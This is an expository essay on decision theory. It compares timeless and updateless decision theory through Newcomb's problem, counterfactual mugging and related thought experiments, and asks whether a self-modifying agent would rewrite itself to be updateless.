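# Would a timeless decision theory agent rewrite itself to be updateless?

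## Timeless decision theory and the idea of a decision theory that endorses itself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will bring about. In most decision theories, the agent assigns each possible outcome a value (its utility), weights that value by the outcome's probability given the act, adds up the results for each act, and takes the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

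Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in an online summary in 2009 and a long paper in 2010. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it runs, given what it has observed. Wei Dai, who was discussing the same puzzles with Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent picks the response to each possible observation that is best by the probabilities it held before observing anything. The two theories agree on many problems, but where they disagree, a TDT agent that can edit its own code seems to have a reason to turn itself into something closer to UDT. The remaining questions are whether it would do so and what exactly it would become.

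### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle behind timeless decision theory, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. A Predictor with a perfect record sets two boxes before you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. You may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. The Predictor has since left, and nothing you do now will change what the boxes hold.

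Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Suppose a CDT agent gives probability q to box B being full. Taking both boxes is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which equals q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000. Whatever q is, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the CDT agent takes both and finds box B empty.

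Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, restates the dispute with causal diagrams, a tool he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. His example is a sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The probability of any complete situation then breaks into factors, one for each node:

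p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler) × p(slippery | wet)

*Conditioning* means revising probabilities after an observation. If you see that the sidewalk is wet, you give zero weight to every possibility in which it is dry, and rain becomes more likely. *Intervening* means setting a node to a value and recomputing only the nodes downstream of it. If you empty a bucket over the sidewalk, you delete the factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler), because rain and the sprinkler no longer determine whether the sidewalk is wet. The sidewalk becomes more slippery, but the probability of rain doesn't change.

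Your *prior* for rain is the probability you gave it before you looked at the sidewalk. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation you might make, such as "take the umbrella if the sidewalk is wet, leave it if it is dry".

In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent intervenes on its own physical act. This cuts the causal arrow to the act from the agent's earlier state of mind, which the Predictor examined, so the act is no longer connected to the contents of box B. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent condition on the act instead. People who take only box B find the million in it, so the EDT agent takes only box B and gets the million.

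But conditioning on one's own act gives the wrong answer in other problems. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also fond of chewing gum. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the death rate in both groups, but most chewers are carriers, so chewing is evidence of having the gene. An EDT agent, at least in the plain form of the theory, therefore gives up gum that would have lowered its risk of dying.

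### The decision node

Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which the agent takes one box and also chews the gum. He starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in each, but you have not done the sum, and a reliable source has told you only that the answer is 669186 or 669168. You give each answer a probability of one half. In an ordinary causal diagram, once you know all the physical causes of two distant events, your remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of your remaining uncertainty about the other. That would put the chance of both screens showing 669186 at a quarter. But the screens will surely match, so the chance should be one half.

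To fix this, he adds a node for the output of the abstract computation "678 × 987", with arrows to both screens. The node represents our ignorance of what follows from things we already know. He says he does not believe that computations exist in a separate realm.

An agent can be in the same position as the calculators. Andy is a person who runs as software, so the Predictor can copy him exactly. At 7 o'clock the Predictor copies him and has the copy make the choice. It fills box B if the copy takes only that box and leaves it empty if the copy takes both. At 8 o'clock Andy himself chooses. Andy and his copy run the same computation, so the diagram needs a node for its output, called the *decision node*, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's. A TDT agent intervenes on this node, whereas a CDT agent would intervene on the 8 o'clock button-press. If the output is "only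 B", the copy and Andy both take only B, and Andy collects $1,000,000. If the output is "both", they both take both boxes and Andy collects $1,000, so a TDT agent takes only box B.

Timeless decision theory still recommends taking one box when the Predictor guesses well but does not copy the agent perfectly. Yudkowsky represents this case by drawing an arrow from the decision node to the prediction and attaching an error rate to it. If the Predictor is right nine times in ten, one box is worth $900,000 on average and two boxes are worth $101,000. In the chewing gum problem, the agent chews because setting the output of its own computation does not change its genes.

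The 2010 paper describes this procedure informally and leaves the formal algorithm for later. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) is more explicit about the order of steps. The agent draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. It conditions on the known starting conditions of its own decision computation, then intervenes on the output node and compares the results. The conditioning is harmless in Newcomb's problem because the agent has seen nothing that reveals what is in box B, but it may not be harmless in a problem where the agent learns something important before it chooses.

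### Wanting to be bound, and wanting to be different

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it makes the choices it would earlier have wanted itself to make. Economists have used the idea since Robert Strotz's work in 1955, and an agent that lacks this consistency can lose money. Yudkowsky uses an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose the roll of a hundred-sided die at noon gives a game a 34% chance of continuing, and a switch sets whether the player then gets a certain $2,400 or a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before noon, a person with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch from the certain $2,400 to the gamble. After noon, if the game is still going, the same person pays another penny to move it back.

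Whether a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem has this fault depends on whether two decisions count as the same when they lead to the same payoff, or only when they also have the same causal effects. Before the Predictor looks, the agent would gladly bind itself to take one box, but afterwards it would rather take both. The CDT theorist can answer that the agent's preferences haven't changed, since it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both times. The difference is that resolving early causes the Predictor to fill the box, while resolving late cannot. Yudkowsky would rather compare decisions by their outcomes. Someone who resolved last week to take one box and someone who decides to do so now both get the million, so he considers the need to resolve early a weakness in the agent. He concedes that a defender of CDT will suspect him of assuming his conclusion.

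He avoids the impasse by using a broader notion. A decision algorithm is *reflectively inconsistent* when an agent using it wishes it had a different one. The agent may be an AI that can rewrite its own source code, or a person who merely regrets being the kind of person who takes both boxes.

In Yudkowsky's account, every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because an agent that wants its later self to choose differently from how it will choose also wants that self to run a different algorithm. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. In his counterexample, a superintelligence offers a parent box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks the box whose label comes first in the alphabet, and picks it *for that reason*. Taking box A to save the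 child does not count, because the superintelligence reads thoughts. An AI in the parent's position would be right to patch its code so that, for one hour on the day in question, it chooses between labelled boxes alphabetically, without considering consequences. The AI is reflectively inconsistent because it wants a different algorithm, one that changes how it arrives at the choice. Its preferences stay the same over time, since both before and during the ordeal it wants to take box A and save the child.

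Yudkowsky does not treat reflective inconsistency as proof of irrationality, because any sensible agent would rewrite itself under a severe enough threat. He counts it against an agent only in fair problems, by which he means problems where the payoff depends solely on what the agent chooses or would choose.

### The test applied to causal decision theory

Suppose a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the Predictor has not yet examined anyone. Today the agent can either leave its code alone or add an exception that makes it take only box B in Newcomb's problem and maximise expected causal consequences everywhere else. It evaluates both options by its present, purely causal rule. Adding the exception will cause the Predictor to foresee one-boxing and fill the box, for a payoff of $1,000,000. Leaving the code alone will cause the box to be empty, for a payoff of $1,000.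 By its own rule, the agent should therefore stop being a pure CDT agent. Yudkowsky claims only that adding the exception beats leaving the code alone, since some third algorithm might beat both. He also allows for an agent so attached to its way of reasoning that no sum would tempt it to change. Such an agent is consistent, but only because it places enormous value on the algorithm itself.

Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the *successor* of a CDT agent, meaning the algorithm the agent installs when it rewrites itself. The successor takes one box if the Predictor examines the agent after the rewrite, but takes both if the examination came first, because a rewrite at 7 o'clock cannot affect a prediction made at 6. Yudkowsky's 2009 summary calls the result a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT". The agent uses CDT to choose its successor, and CDT assigns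 no benefit to changing how the successor responds to a prediction already made. What a TDT agent would turn into likewise depends on TDT's own calculation.

Defenders of CDT can accept the whole computation without changing their view. In a 1999 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, the philosopher James Joyce invents a two-boxer named Rachel and a one-boxer named Irene. When Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were like Irene, Rachel says yes, since being that type would have made her rich. But she was not that type, so the million was never available to her and $1,000 was the most she could get. She envies Irene's options, but still thinks that taking the $1,000 was right for anyone in her own position. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel needs to envy only Irene's choice, and that a choice is not like a gene. That seems a fair reply to the comparison with a fixed trait, but it doesn't address Rachel's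 main point, that wanting to have been a certain kind of agent is different from judging that a certain act is right once the facts are settled.

Yudkowsky also admits a gap in the test itself. He had "never seen a formal framework" for calculating the expected utility of one whole decision algorithm against another. Without one, nobody can simply rank CDT, TDT and UDT by how much an agent should want to run them. But one can take a particular problem, work out what each algorithm would choose and earn, and see whether the agent would prefer to switch. A single problem where it would switch is enough to show inconsistency, while passing many problems doesn't guarantee that it will pass the next.

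Yudkowsky designed TDT to pass this test. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he claims that TDT is reflectively consistent wherever the payoff depends on the type of decision the agent makes and not on the exact algorithm behind it. He also claims that a careful version handles 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. Dai soon offered a counterexample in the comments. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Dai's version, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. You submit an AI to play against AIs that run TDT, cannot modify themselves, and know your AI's code. Each TDT AI has an even chance of facing your AI or another TDT AI.

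If you submit a CDT player, a TDT player facing it reasons that cooperating brings 5 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2.5. Defecting would bring only 1, because its fellow TDT players would defect too. So the TDT player cooperates, and your CDT player defects and collects 6, where a TDT player would have collected 5. A TDT agent that had to play the game itself, and could rewrite itself first, would therefore stop being a TDT agent.

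Yudkowsky answered that the case lies outside his class of problems, because the other players respond to how your decision depends on theirs and not just to the decision. He also wondered whether the TDT players might do better to defect against anyone who submits a CDT player, but left that open. His first answer holds, but it makes his argument depend entirely on the restriction to problems where only the choice matters.

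Newcomb's problem belongs to that class, and a TDT agent that expects to face it has nothing to gain from rewriting itself, because it will already take one box and get the million. Counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for money after the agent loses a coin toss, appears to belong there too. In that problem, the agent learns how the coin fell before it chooses. Would a TDT agent that expects to face counterfactual mugging also have nothing to gain from a rewrite?

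## How updating before choosing makes the agent want to bind itself

A TDT agent that expects to face counterfactual mugging has something to gain by binding itself. Before the coin toss, it wants its later self to hand over the money if it loses, but a later self that has lost the toss will keep the money. This conflict arises because the agent first conditions on what it has observed and then tries out settings of its decision node.

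### The order of the steps

The informal description in the 2010 paper doesn't make clear when the agent takes its observations into account. Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a choice should still look best once you know you have made it.

He had been more definite a year earlier, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a long reply to Gary Drescher, who had sketched a decision theory of his own on LessWrong. Together with the short version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, it gives this procedure:

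1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation, with a decision node for the output of your own computation.
2. Condition on what you know about the starting state of that computation and about the rest of the universe.
3. For each action, set the decision node to that action. Cut the node off from everything that feeds into it, and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Weight the utility of each outcome by the resulting probability, add up, and return the action with the highest total.

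Both texts print the same formula. In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks the action A that maximises

Σ over outcomes O of U(O) × P(output = A □→ O | rest of universe)

The boxed arrow means "if the output were A, O would happen", and the agent works this out by intervening. The vertical bar means "given", as it did in the sidewalk example. So the agent has already included whatever it knows about the rest of the universe in the probabilities when it starts comparing actions.

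Drescher had pointed out that without the cut in step 3, an agent can misjudge what an action is worth. Suppose action 7 is worth 7 and action 6 is worth 6. An agent that has already valued action 7 reasons, "I always pick the best option, so if I pick action 6, it must be worth at least 7." This contradicts action 6's actual value. The agent avoids the contradiction by cutting the decision node off from the reasoning that leads up to it, because it then can't infer anything about that reasoning from the output it is imagining.

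The conditioning in step 2 is useful too. In the chewing gum problem, an agent that only cut the node would correctly chew, but it would assume it had the average person's risk of carrying the gene. An agent that first inspects its own utility function and finds that it likes gum still chews, but it learns that its risk is higher than average. So Yudkowsky had a good reason to put conditioning first. Conditioning also gives the agent accurate probabilities in counterfactual mugging, since the coin really did land tails.

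### Losing the toss

Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same discussions, devised a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You know the rules, you trust the predictor, and you will never play again. The predictor now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

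| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| You are someone who pays on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| You are someone who refuses on tails | $0 | $0 |

The diagram needs a node for the coin, a decision node for what your computation returns when the predictor asks for the money, a node for the prediction, and a node for the money you end up with. An arrow runs from the decision node to the prediction, because the predictor gets its answer by working out what your computation would return. The probability of any complete situation, for a given output, breaks into these factors:

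p(coin) × p(prediction | output) × p(money | coin, prediction, output)

In step 2, the agent conditions on tails, so p(heads) drops from one half to zero. In step 3, it sets the decision node to "pay" and then to "refuse":

- Pay: 0 × $10,000 + 1 × (−$100) = −$100
- Refuse: 0 × $0 + 1 × $0 = $0

It refuses.

Setting the decision node to "pay" correctly changes the prediction to "would pay", just as the prediction changes with the output in Newcomb's problem. But the prediction affects the money only if the coin lands heads. The agent has already updated on tails, so it multiplies the $10,000 by a probability of zero when it calculates the expected value of paying.

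TDT's formula weights every outcome by its probability conditional on the rest of the universe, so once the agent has seen the coin land tails, heads has a weight of zero. One could object that updating is a matter of what to believe, and that TDT only tells an agent what to do with its beliefs. A TDT agent might then still pay, since the same computation settles what happens on heads and on tails, and the agent should count both. But heads has a weight of zero whether updating is part of TDT or happens before TDT starts, and an agent that restored the weight to one half would be following a different theory.

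In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky mentions several open problems with TDT and adds that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of them with their updateless theory, though he doesn't say there which one.

### What a binding device is worth

An hour before the toss, the agent has the same utilities and uses the same formula, but it has no result to condition on, so it assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each. Someone offers to sell it a device that will make it pay if the predictor asks. The predictor will know about the device and take it into account.

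The agent expects 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 with the device. Without it, the later self will refuse to pay on tails, the predictor will know this, and the agent will get nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails. So if each dollar is worth the same to the agent, it should be willing to pay up to $4,950 for the device. At exactly that price, it would gain $5,050 on heads and lose $5,050 on tails.

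The device is only worth this much if nobody can undo it. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent would pay up to $100 to remove the device. If it could do so for less, it would, the predictor would foresee that, and the agent would never get the $10,000.

The agent can want to bind itself even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r, whether the agent would pay or refuse. On heads, an agent that has bound itself gets the $10,000 if the predictor is right, and an agent that would refuse gets it if the predictor is wrong.

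- Bound to pay: 0.5 × r × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = 5,000r − 50
- Would refuse: 0.5 × (1 − r) × $10,000 = 5,000(1 − r)

Binding therefore gains 5,000(2r − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive whenever r is above 0.505.

| Predictor's accuracy | Bound to pay | Would refuse | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 | $3,950 |
| 75% | $3,700 | $1,250 | $2,450 |
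| 60% | $2,950 | $2,000 | $950 |
| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 | $0 |
| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 | −$50 |

The threshold is so low because the prize is a hundred times the payment. In his paper, Yudkowsky argues that the case against causal decision theory needs no threshold, because if other people can guess our choices even 0.0001 better than chance, an agent that ignores this gets its expected utilities slightly wrong. That is true here as well. But with r at 0.5001, being an agent that pays raises the expected prize by only $1 and has an expected cost of $50, so refusing is still the better policy.

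Once the TDT agent learns that the coin landed tails, it values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, whether the predictor is perfect or guesses at random.

The agent is dynamically inconsistent in the ordinary sense, because it fails to choose what it would earlier have wanted itself to choose. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper uses the term more narrowly, for agents that would prefer different precommitments at different times "without having learned new information". The TDT agent falls outside this narrower sense because it has learned that the coin landed tails. The exception for new information makes sense for someone who plans a picnic and cancels it when it rains. It seems less suitable here, because the agent had already planned to pay if the coin landed tails, and it drops that plan when the coin does. Either way, the agent is reflectively inconsistent, since beforehand, by its own calculation,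 it would rather have an algorithm that pays.

### The same sum without the update

Dai's updateless theory gives $4,950 as the value of paying both before and after the toss. The LessWrong contributor Benja spelled out the calculation in *SUDT* (2014), which presents a simplified version of Dai's theory for working through examples. A problem consists of a set of possible worlds with prior probabilities, a set of situations in which the agent has to choose, and the actions available in each situation. For each world and each policy, the description of the problem fixes an outcome, and each outcome has a utility. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

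Σ over worlds w of P(w) × U(outcome of π in w)

Counterfactual mugging has two worlds, heads and tails, each with probability one half. The agent has to choose only when the predictor asks for $100 after tails. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth $0, so the agent pays.

The calculation departs from TDT's at step 2. The agent still uses its observation to look up what its policy tells it to do in that situation, but the observation doesn't change the weights. Yudkowsky describes this in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* as "a never-updated weighting on all possible universes". Each outcome depends on a world and a whole policy, so what the agent would do on tails can affect what it gets on heads. The formula doesn't mark any world as the one the agent is in.

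Benja's own version of the mugging has much higher stakes. A coin with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads has landed heads, and the predictor asks you to choose between H and T. If you choose H, it will build a benevolent AI. If you choose T, it will destroy the world. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have predicted your choice on heads, then destroyed the world if it expected H or built the AI if it expected T. An agent that updates first is sure that the coin landed heads, so it chooses H, which guarantees the good outcome. By the prior, the policy of choosing H has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a good outcome, while the policy of choosing T has a 999 in 1,000 chance. The updateless agent therefore chooses T, even though this destroys the world it is in. A TDT agent would choose H at that point, but before the toss it would have strongly wanted a device that made it choose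 T.

In both cases the observation rules out one side of the coin completely. Benja also discusses a problem by another contributor, Psy-Kosh, in which the observation only makes one side unlikely. The predictor puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same biased coin. If it lands heads, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the predictor asks everybody to choose H or T, and the outcome is good if they all choose H. If it lands tails, the predictor picks one person at random and asks only that person, and the outcome is good if the answer is T. Everyone has the same aims and the same way of reasoning.

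Suppose the predictor asks you. On tails there was only a one in a million chance that it would pick you, so the probability of heads is now

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.999

A TDT agent in your position treats its output as everyone's output. It calculates that H succeeds with probability 0.999 and T with probability 0.001, so it chooses H. Before the toss, the same agent would have calculated that a group committed to H succeeds with probability 0.001 and a group committed to T with probability 0.999. In almost every tails world, the predictor picks someone else. When the agent conditions on having been asked, it discards nearly all of these worlds, even though its way of choosing also determines what the other person says in them. Benja accepts that 0.999 is the right probability to assign to the coin once the predictor has asked you, but thinks it is a mistake to use this figure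 in the expected utility calculation.

### Paying not to know

The agent could also get the benefit of binding itself by staying ignorant of how the coin landed. Suppose the coin has landed, but the predictor doesn't reveal the result. The predictor asks the agent for an envelope containing $100, which it will return if the coin landed heads and keep if it landed tails. As before, if the coin landed heads, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the money on tails.

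The TDT agent has no result to condition on, so it gives heads a probability of one half. Handing over the envelope is worth $4,950 in expectation and keeping it is worth $0, so the agent hands it over without using any device or changing its algorithm.

Suppose a bystander has seen the coin and offers to reveal it before the agent answers. If the agent listens and hears "tails", it will keep the envelope. The predictor knows this, so it will not pay the $10,000 if the coin landed heads. The agent therefore gets $0 if it listens, however the coin fell, and $4,950 on average if it doesn't. It should pay up to $4,950 to keep the bystander quiet, the same amount it would pay for the device.

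This is odd, because free information can't lower your expected payoff in an ordinary decision, where you can always ignore it. The TDT agent can't ignore the result of the toss, because its procedure requires it to condition on what it knows.

Yudkowsky uses a case of this kind against causal decision theory (CDT). In his modified Newcomb's problem, there is a 90% chance that the Predictor fills box B or leaves it empty before the agent chooses, and a 10% chance that it waits and fills the box according to what the agent actually does. A CDT agent that doesn't know which will happen takes only box B, because a 10% chance of causing a million dollars to appear is worth far more than $1,000. A friend offers to find out in advance which will happen. With that information, the agent will take both boxes and get $1,000 if the Predictor moves first, or take only box B and get $1,000,000 if it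 waits. The agent therefore expects 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900 with the information and $1,000,000 without it, so it should pay up to $899,100 not to be told.

Yudkowsky calls a willingness to pay for ignorance "a terrible sign" in a decision theory. A TDT agent avoids this problem in his example because it takes only box B no matter when the Predictor moves, so it has no reason to avoid the friend. But in counterfactual mugging, a TDT agent is willing to pay for ignorance. Anyone who finds his example persuasive against CDT should also count the envelope case against TDT, unless they can show a relevant difference between the two cases.

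### When the agent's choice explains what it sees

A TDT agent does not treat everything it has observed as fixed. Yudkowsky's standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in a desert, and a selfish driver who is good at reading people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 when you get there. You arrive in the city and must decide whether to pay.

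A CDT agent reasons that paying now can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so it keeps the money. An EDT agent already knows that it has been rescued, so refusing wouldn't be evidence against the rescue, and it also keeps the money. The driver foresees this and leaves both of them in the desert. According to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a TDT agent reasons that if it had decided not to pay, the driver would have left it behind. It therefore pays, and the driver, who foresees this, picks it up.

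The agent in the city knows for certain that the driver rescued it, just as the agent in counterfactual mugging knows for certain that the coin landed tails. But the two facts are in different places in the diagram. The rescue is downstream of the decision node, because the driver's choice depends on his prediction, which depends on the agent's output. In step 3 the agent recomputes everything downstream, and Yudkowsky states that this includes consequences it already knows about. The coin is upstream and determines what the predictor tells the agent. Nothing the agent does could have changed how the coin landed, so the agent holds the result fixed.

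The difference is clear in a variant of the mugging where the predictor places the coin on the table instead of tossing it. It places the coin heads up if it expects the agent to pay when shown tails, and tails up if it expects the agent to refuse. The payments are the same as before, but the coin is now downstream of the decision node. Setting the output to "pay" puts the coin heads up and brings $10,000, while setting it to "refuse" puts it tails up and brings nothing. A TDT agent would therefore pay even while looking at tails, so the predictor would place the coin heads up.

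Such a diagram is hard to draw because the arrows seem to run in a circle, which causal diagrams don't allow. The rescue depends on the agent's output, but the agent in the city takes the rescue into account when it computes that output. The natural solution is to let the decision node stand for what the computation returns *when given the input* "I am in the city". That is a fact about the computation, so it holds even if the agent never gets to the city, and the driver can work it out in the desert. Whether the agent ever receives that input is a separate matter, further downstream in the diagram.

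### The transparent boxes

The distinction matters most when the agent can see what is in the boxes. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed such a version of Newcomb's problem in 1978, and Yudkowsky calls it the Transparent Newcomb's Problem. The subject opens the box that may hold $1 million, then decides whether to also take the $1,000 in the other box. In Gibbard and Harper's story, a million people have played. Of the 10,000 who found the million, only 100 also took the thousand. The other 9,900 explained that people who take the thousand in that position don't become millionaires.

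To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the Predictor is perfect and puts the million in the box if and only if it expects you to leave the thousand on seeing the million. You look and see the million. TDT's recommendation depends on how you treat what you have seen.

If the agent treats the full box as fixed, it takes the thousand too, because it then gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But the Predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so agents of this kind never see a full box and get only $1,000.

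If the agent treats the box's contents as depending on its decision, it compares two outcomes. If it sets its output to "take the thousand", the Predictor expects this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. If it sets its output to "leave it", the Predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000, so it chooses to leave the thousand.

Summarizing TDT as a theory that updates on its observations and then chooses suggests the first answer, but Yudkowsky's texts support the second. The contents of the box depend on the prediction, which depends on the agent's output, so the box is downstream of that output, as the rescue is in Parfit's story. The rule about recomputing known consequences therefore applies. That rule also explains why the formula conditions on the *rest* of the universe, if that means everything except what follows from the agent's output.

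Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to pass up a thousand dollars lying in plain view when the million is already yours, and they note that causal and evidential decision theory both say to take it. Yudkowsky replies in his 2010 paper that "any reflectively consistent decision theory would necessarily pass up the thousand." He argues that an agent choosing its algorithm before the Predictor moves would compare $1,000,000 for an algorithm that leaves the thousand with $1,000 for one that takes it. If its present algorithm takes the thousand, it will want a different one. He thinks passing up the thousand seems absurd because people judge the choice by the decision theory they already have, and judging that way would rule out ever changing to a better one.

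The argument assumes that the agent cares about payoffs and not about its algorithm for its own sake, and it doesn't show that leaving the thousand is rational in any further sense. But if it works for the transparent boxes, it also works for counterfactual mugging. An agent choosing its algorithm before the toss would expect $4,950 from one that pays and $0 from one that refuses. By the same reasoning, any reflectively consistent theory would pay the $100. A TDT agent leaves the thousand because its decision affects what is in the box, but it refuses to pay the $100 because its decision doesn't affect how the coin lands.

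This is hard to reconcile with another part of the 2010 paper. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary agent called Gloria, who faces only problems in which her decision is the only thing about her that affects the payoff. She knows the rules of the problem, works out which lottery over outcomes goes with each possible decision, and makes the decision with the best lottery. In counterfactual mugging, deciding to pay on tails gives an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, so Gloria would pay. Yudkowsky says that a TDT agent with full knowledge of such a problem makes the same decision as Gloria, but under the procedure he gave in 2009, a TDT agent would not pay. If Gloria also recalculated her lotteries after seeing the coin, she would want to bind herself beforehand, but Yudkowsky introduced her as an agent who never needs to.

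## The view that an agent should be updateless from the start

If a TDT agent would pay up to $4,950 for a device that makes it hand over $100 when it loses the toss, it seems that the agent should have been disposed to hand over the $100 from the start. Supporters of updateless decision theory (UDT) draw this conclusion. A binding device costs money, somebody has to offer it, and the agent has to anticipate the problem. An agent that is already updateless gets the same benefit without a device, even if it first hears of the predictor after the coin has landed.

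### The argument and the premise that opponents deny

The full argument has five premises:

1. Counterfactual mugging is a fair problem, because the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on how it reaches its choice.
2. Before the toss, a TDT agent calculates by its own formula that it would do better with an algorithm that pays on tails.
3. The simplest general algorithm that pays in such problems evaluates its responses by the prior, without updating on what it has observed.
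4. By the same calculation, an agent that already runs this algorithm does at least as well as one that starts with TDT and binds itself later, and it saves the cost of binding.
5. If an agent's own calculation recommends, before an observation, a certain response to that observation, then the response is still the right one afterwards. (This is the premise that opponents deny.)

Therefore an agent should be updateless from the start, and it should pay when the coin lands tails.

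Premises 1 to 4 are about which kind of agent it is good to be, and only premise 5 is about what to do once you know that you have lost. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a version of premise 5 in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to predictably behave as though you had bound yourself. Under their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose the output of its decision function that leads to the best outcome.

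Yudkowsky and Soares also report that two defenders of causal decision theory (CDT), Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself against its own later choices. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they would rather keep the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. This reply is partly a decision about how to use a word, and it wouldn't persuade Rachel, Joyce's two-boxer, who already agrees that she would be richer if she were a different type of person.

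Another of their arguments is harder for Rachel to answer. They say that supporters of every theory could agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. It would be strange, they argue, if the correct theory were a different one, whose textbooks a loving parent ought to hide from her. This does make it look odd that a good way to be could differ from the right way to act. But the parent is judging before knowing what problems the daughter will meet. A parent who knew that she would face only one coin toss, and that it had landed tails, might well wish that she followed a different theory for that one decision.

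### Dai's algorithm

Yudkowsky accepted premise 2 before he had an algorithm of the kind premise 3 requires. In a 2009 post, he listed counterfactual mugging, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, among the problems his theory couldn't solve. He thought paying was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay. But he conceded he had no general theory that recommended paying. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, and he had no formal account of how a choice made in one state of knowledge could depend on the choice he would make in another.

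Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, offered such an account. Imagine an AI that knows its own source code, S, and has a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. It has to return some output Y. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of returning something else. Any program that runs S on X as one of its steps would receive Y. A program that runs different code, but code logically equivalent to S, would receive Y as well. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that has S running somewhere inside it. His algorithm works as follows:

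1. The designers give the agent a list of programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, that the universe might be, together with a utility function over the ways in which all of them might run. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, this amounts to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run.
2. The agent receives the input X.
3. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on X. It can't deduce everything, so Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities.
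4. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility.

In symbols, with E1 for a complete run of P1, E2 for a complete run of P2 and so on, the agent picks the Y that maximises

Σ over (E1, E2, …) of P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

The agent never lowers a program's weight because of what it has seen. It uses X only to find where its present choice makes a difference. A program that never runs S on X, and doesn't depend on that output in any other way, runs identically whatever the agent chooses, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison. Dai points out that the agent doesn't need to set the probabilities of such programs to zero and rescale the others.

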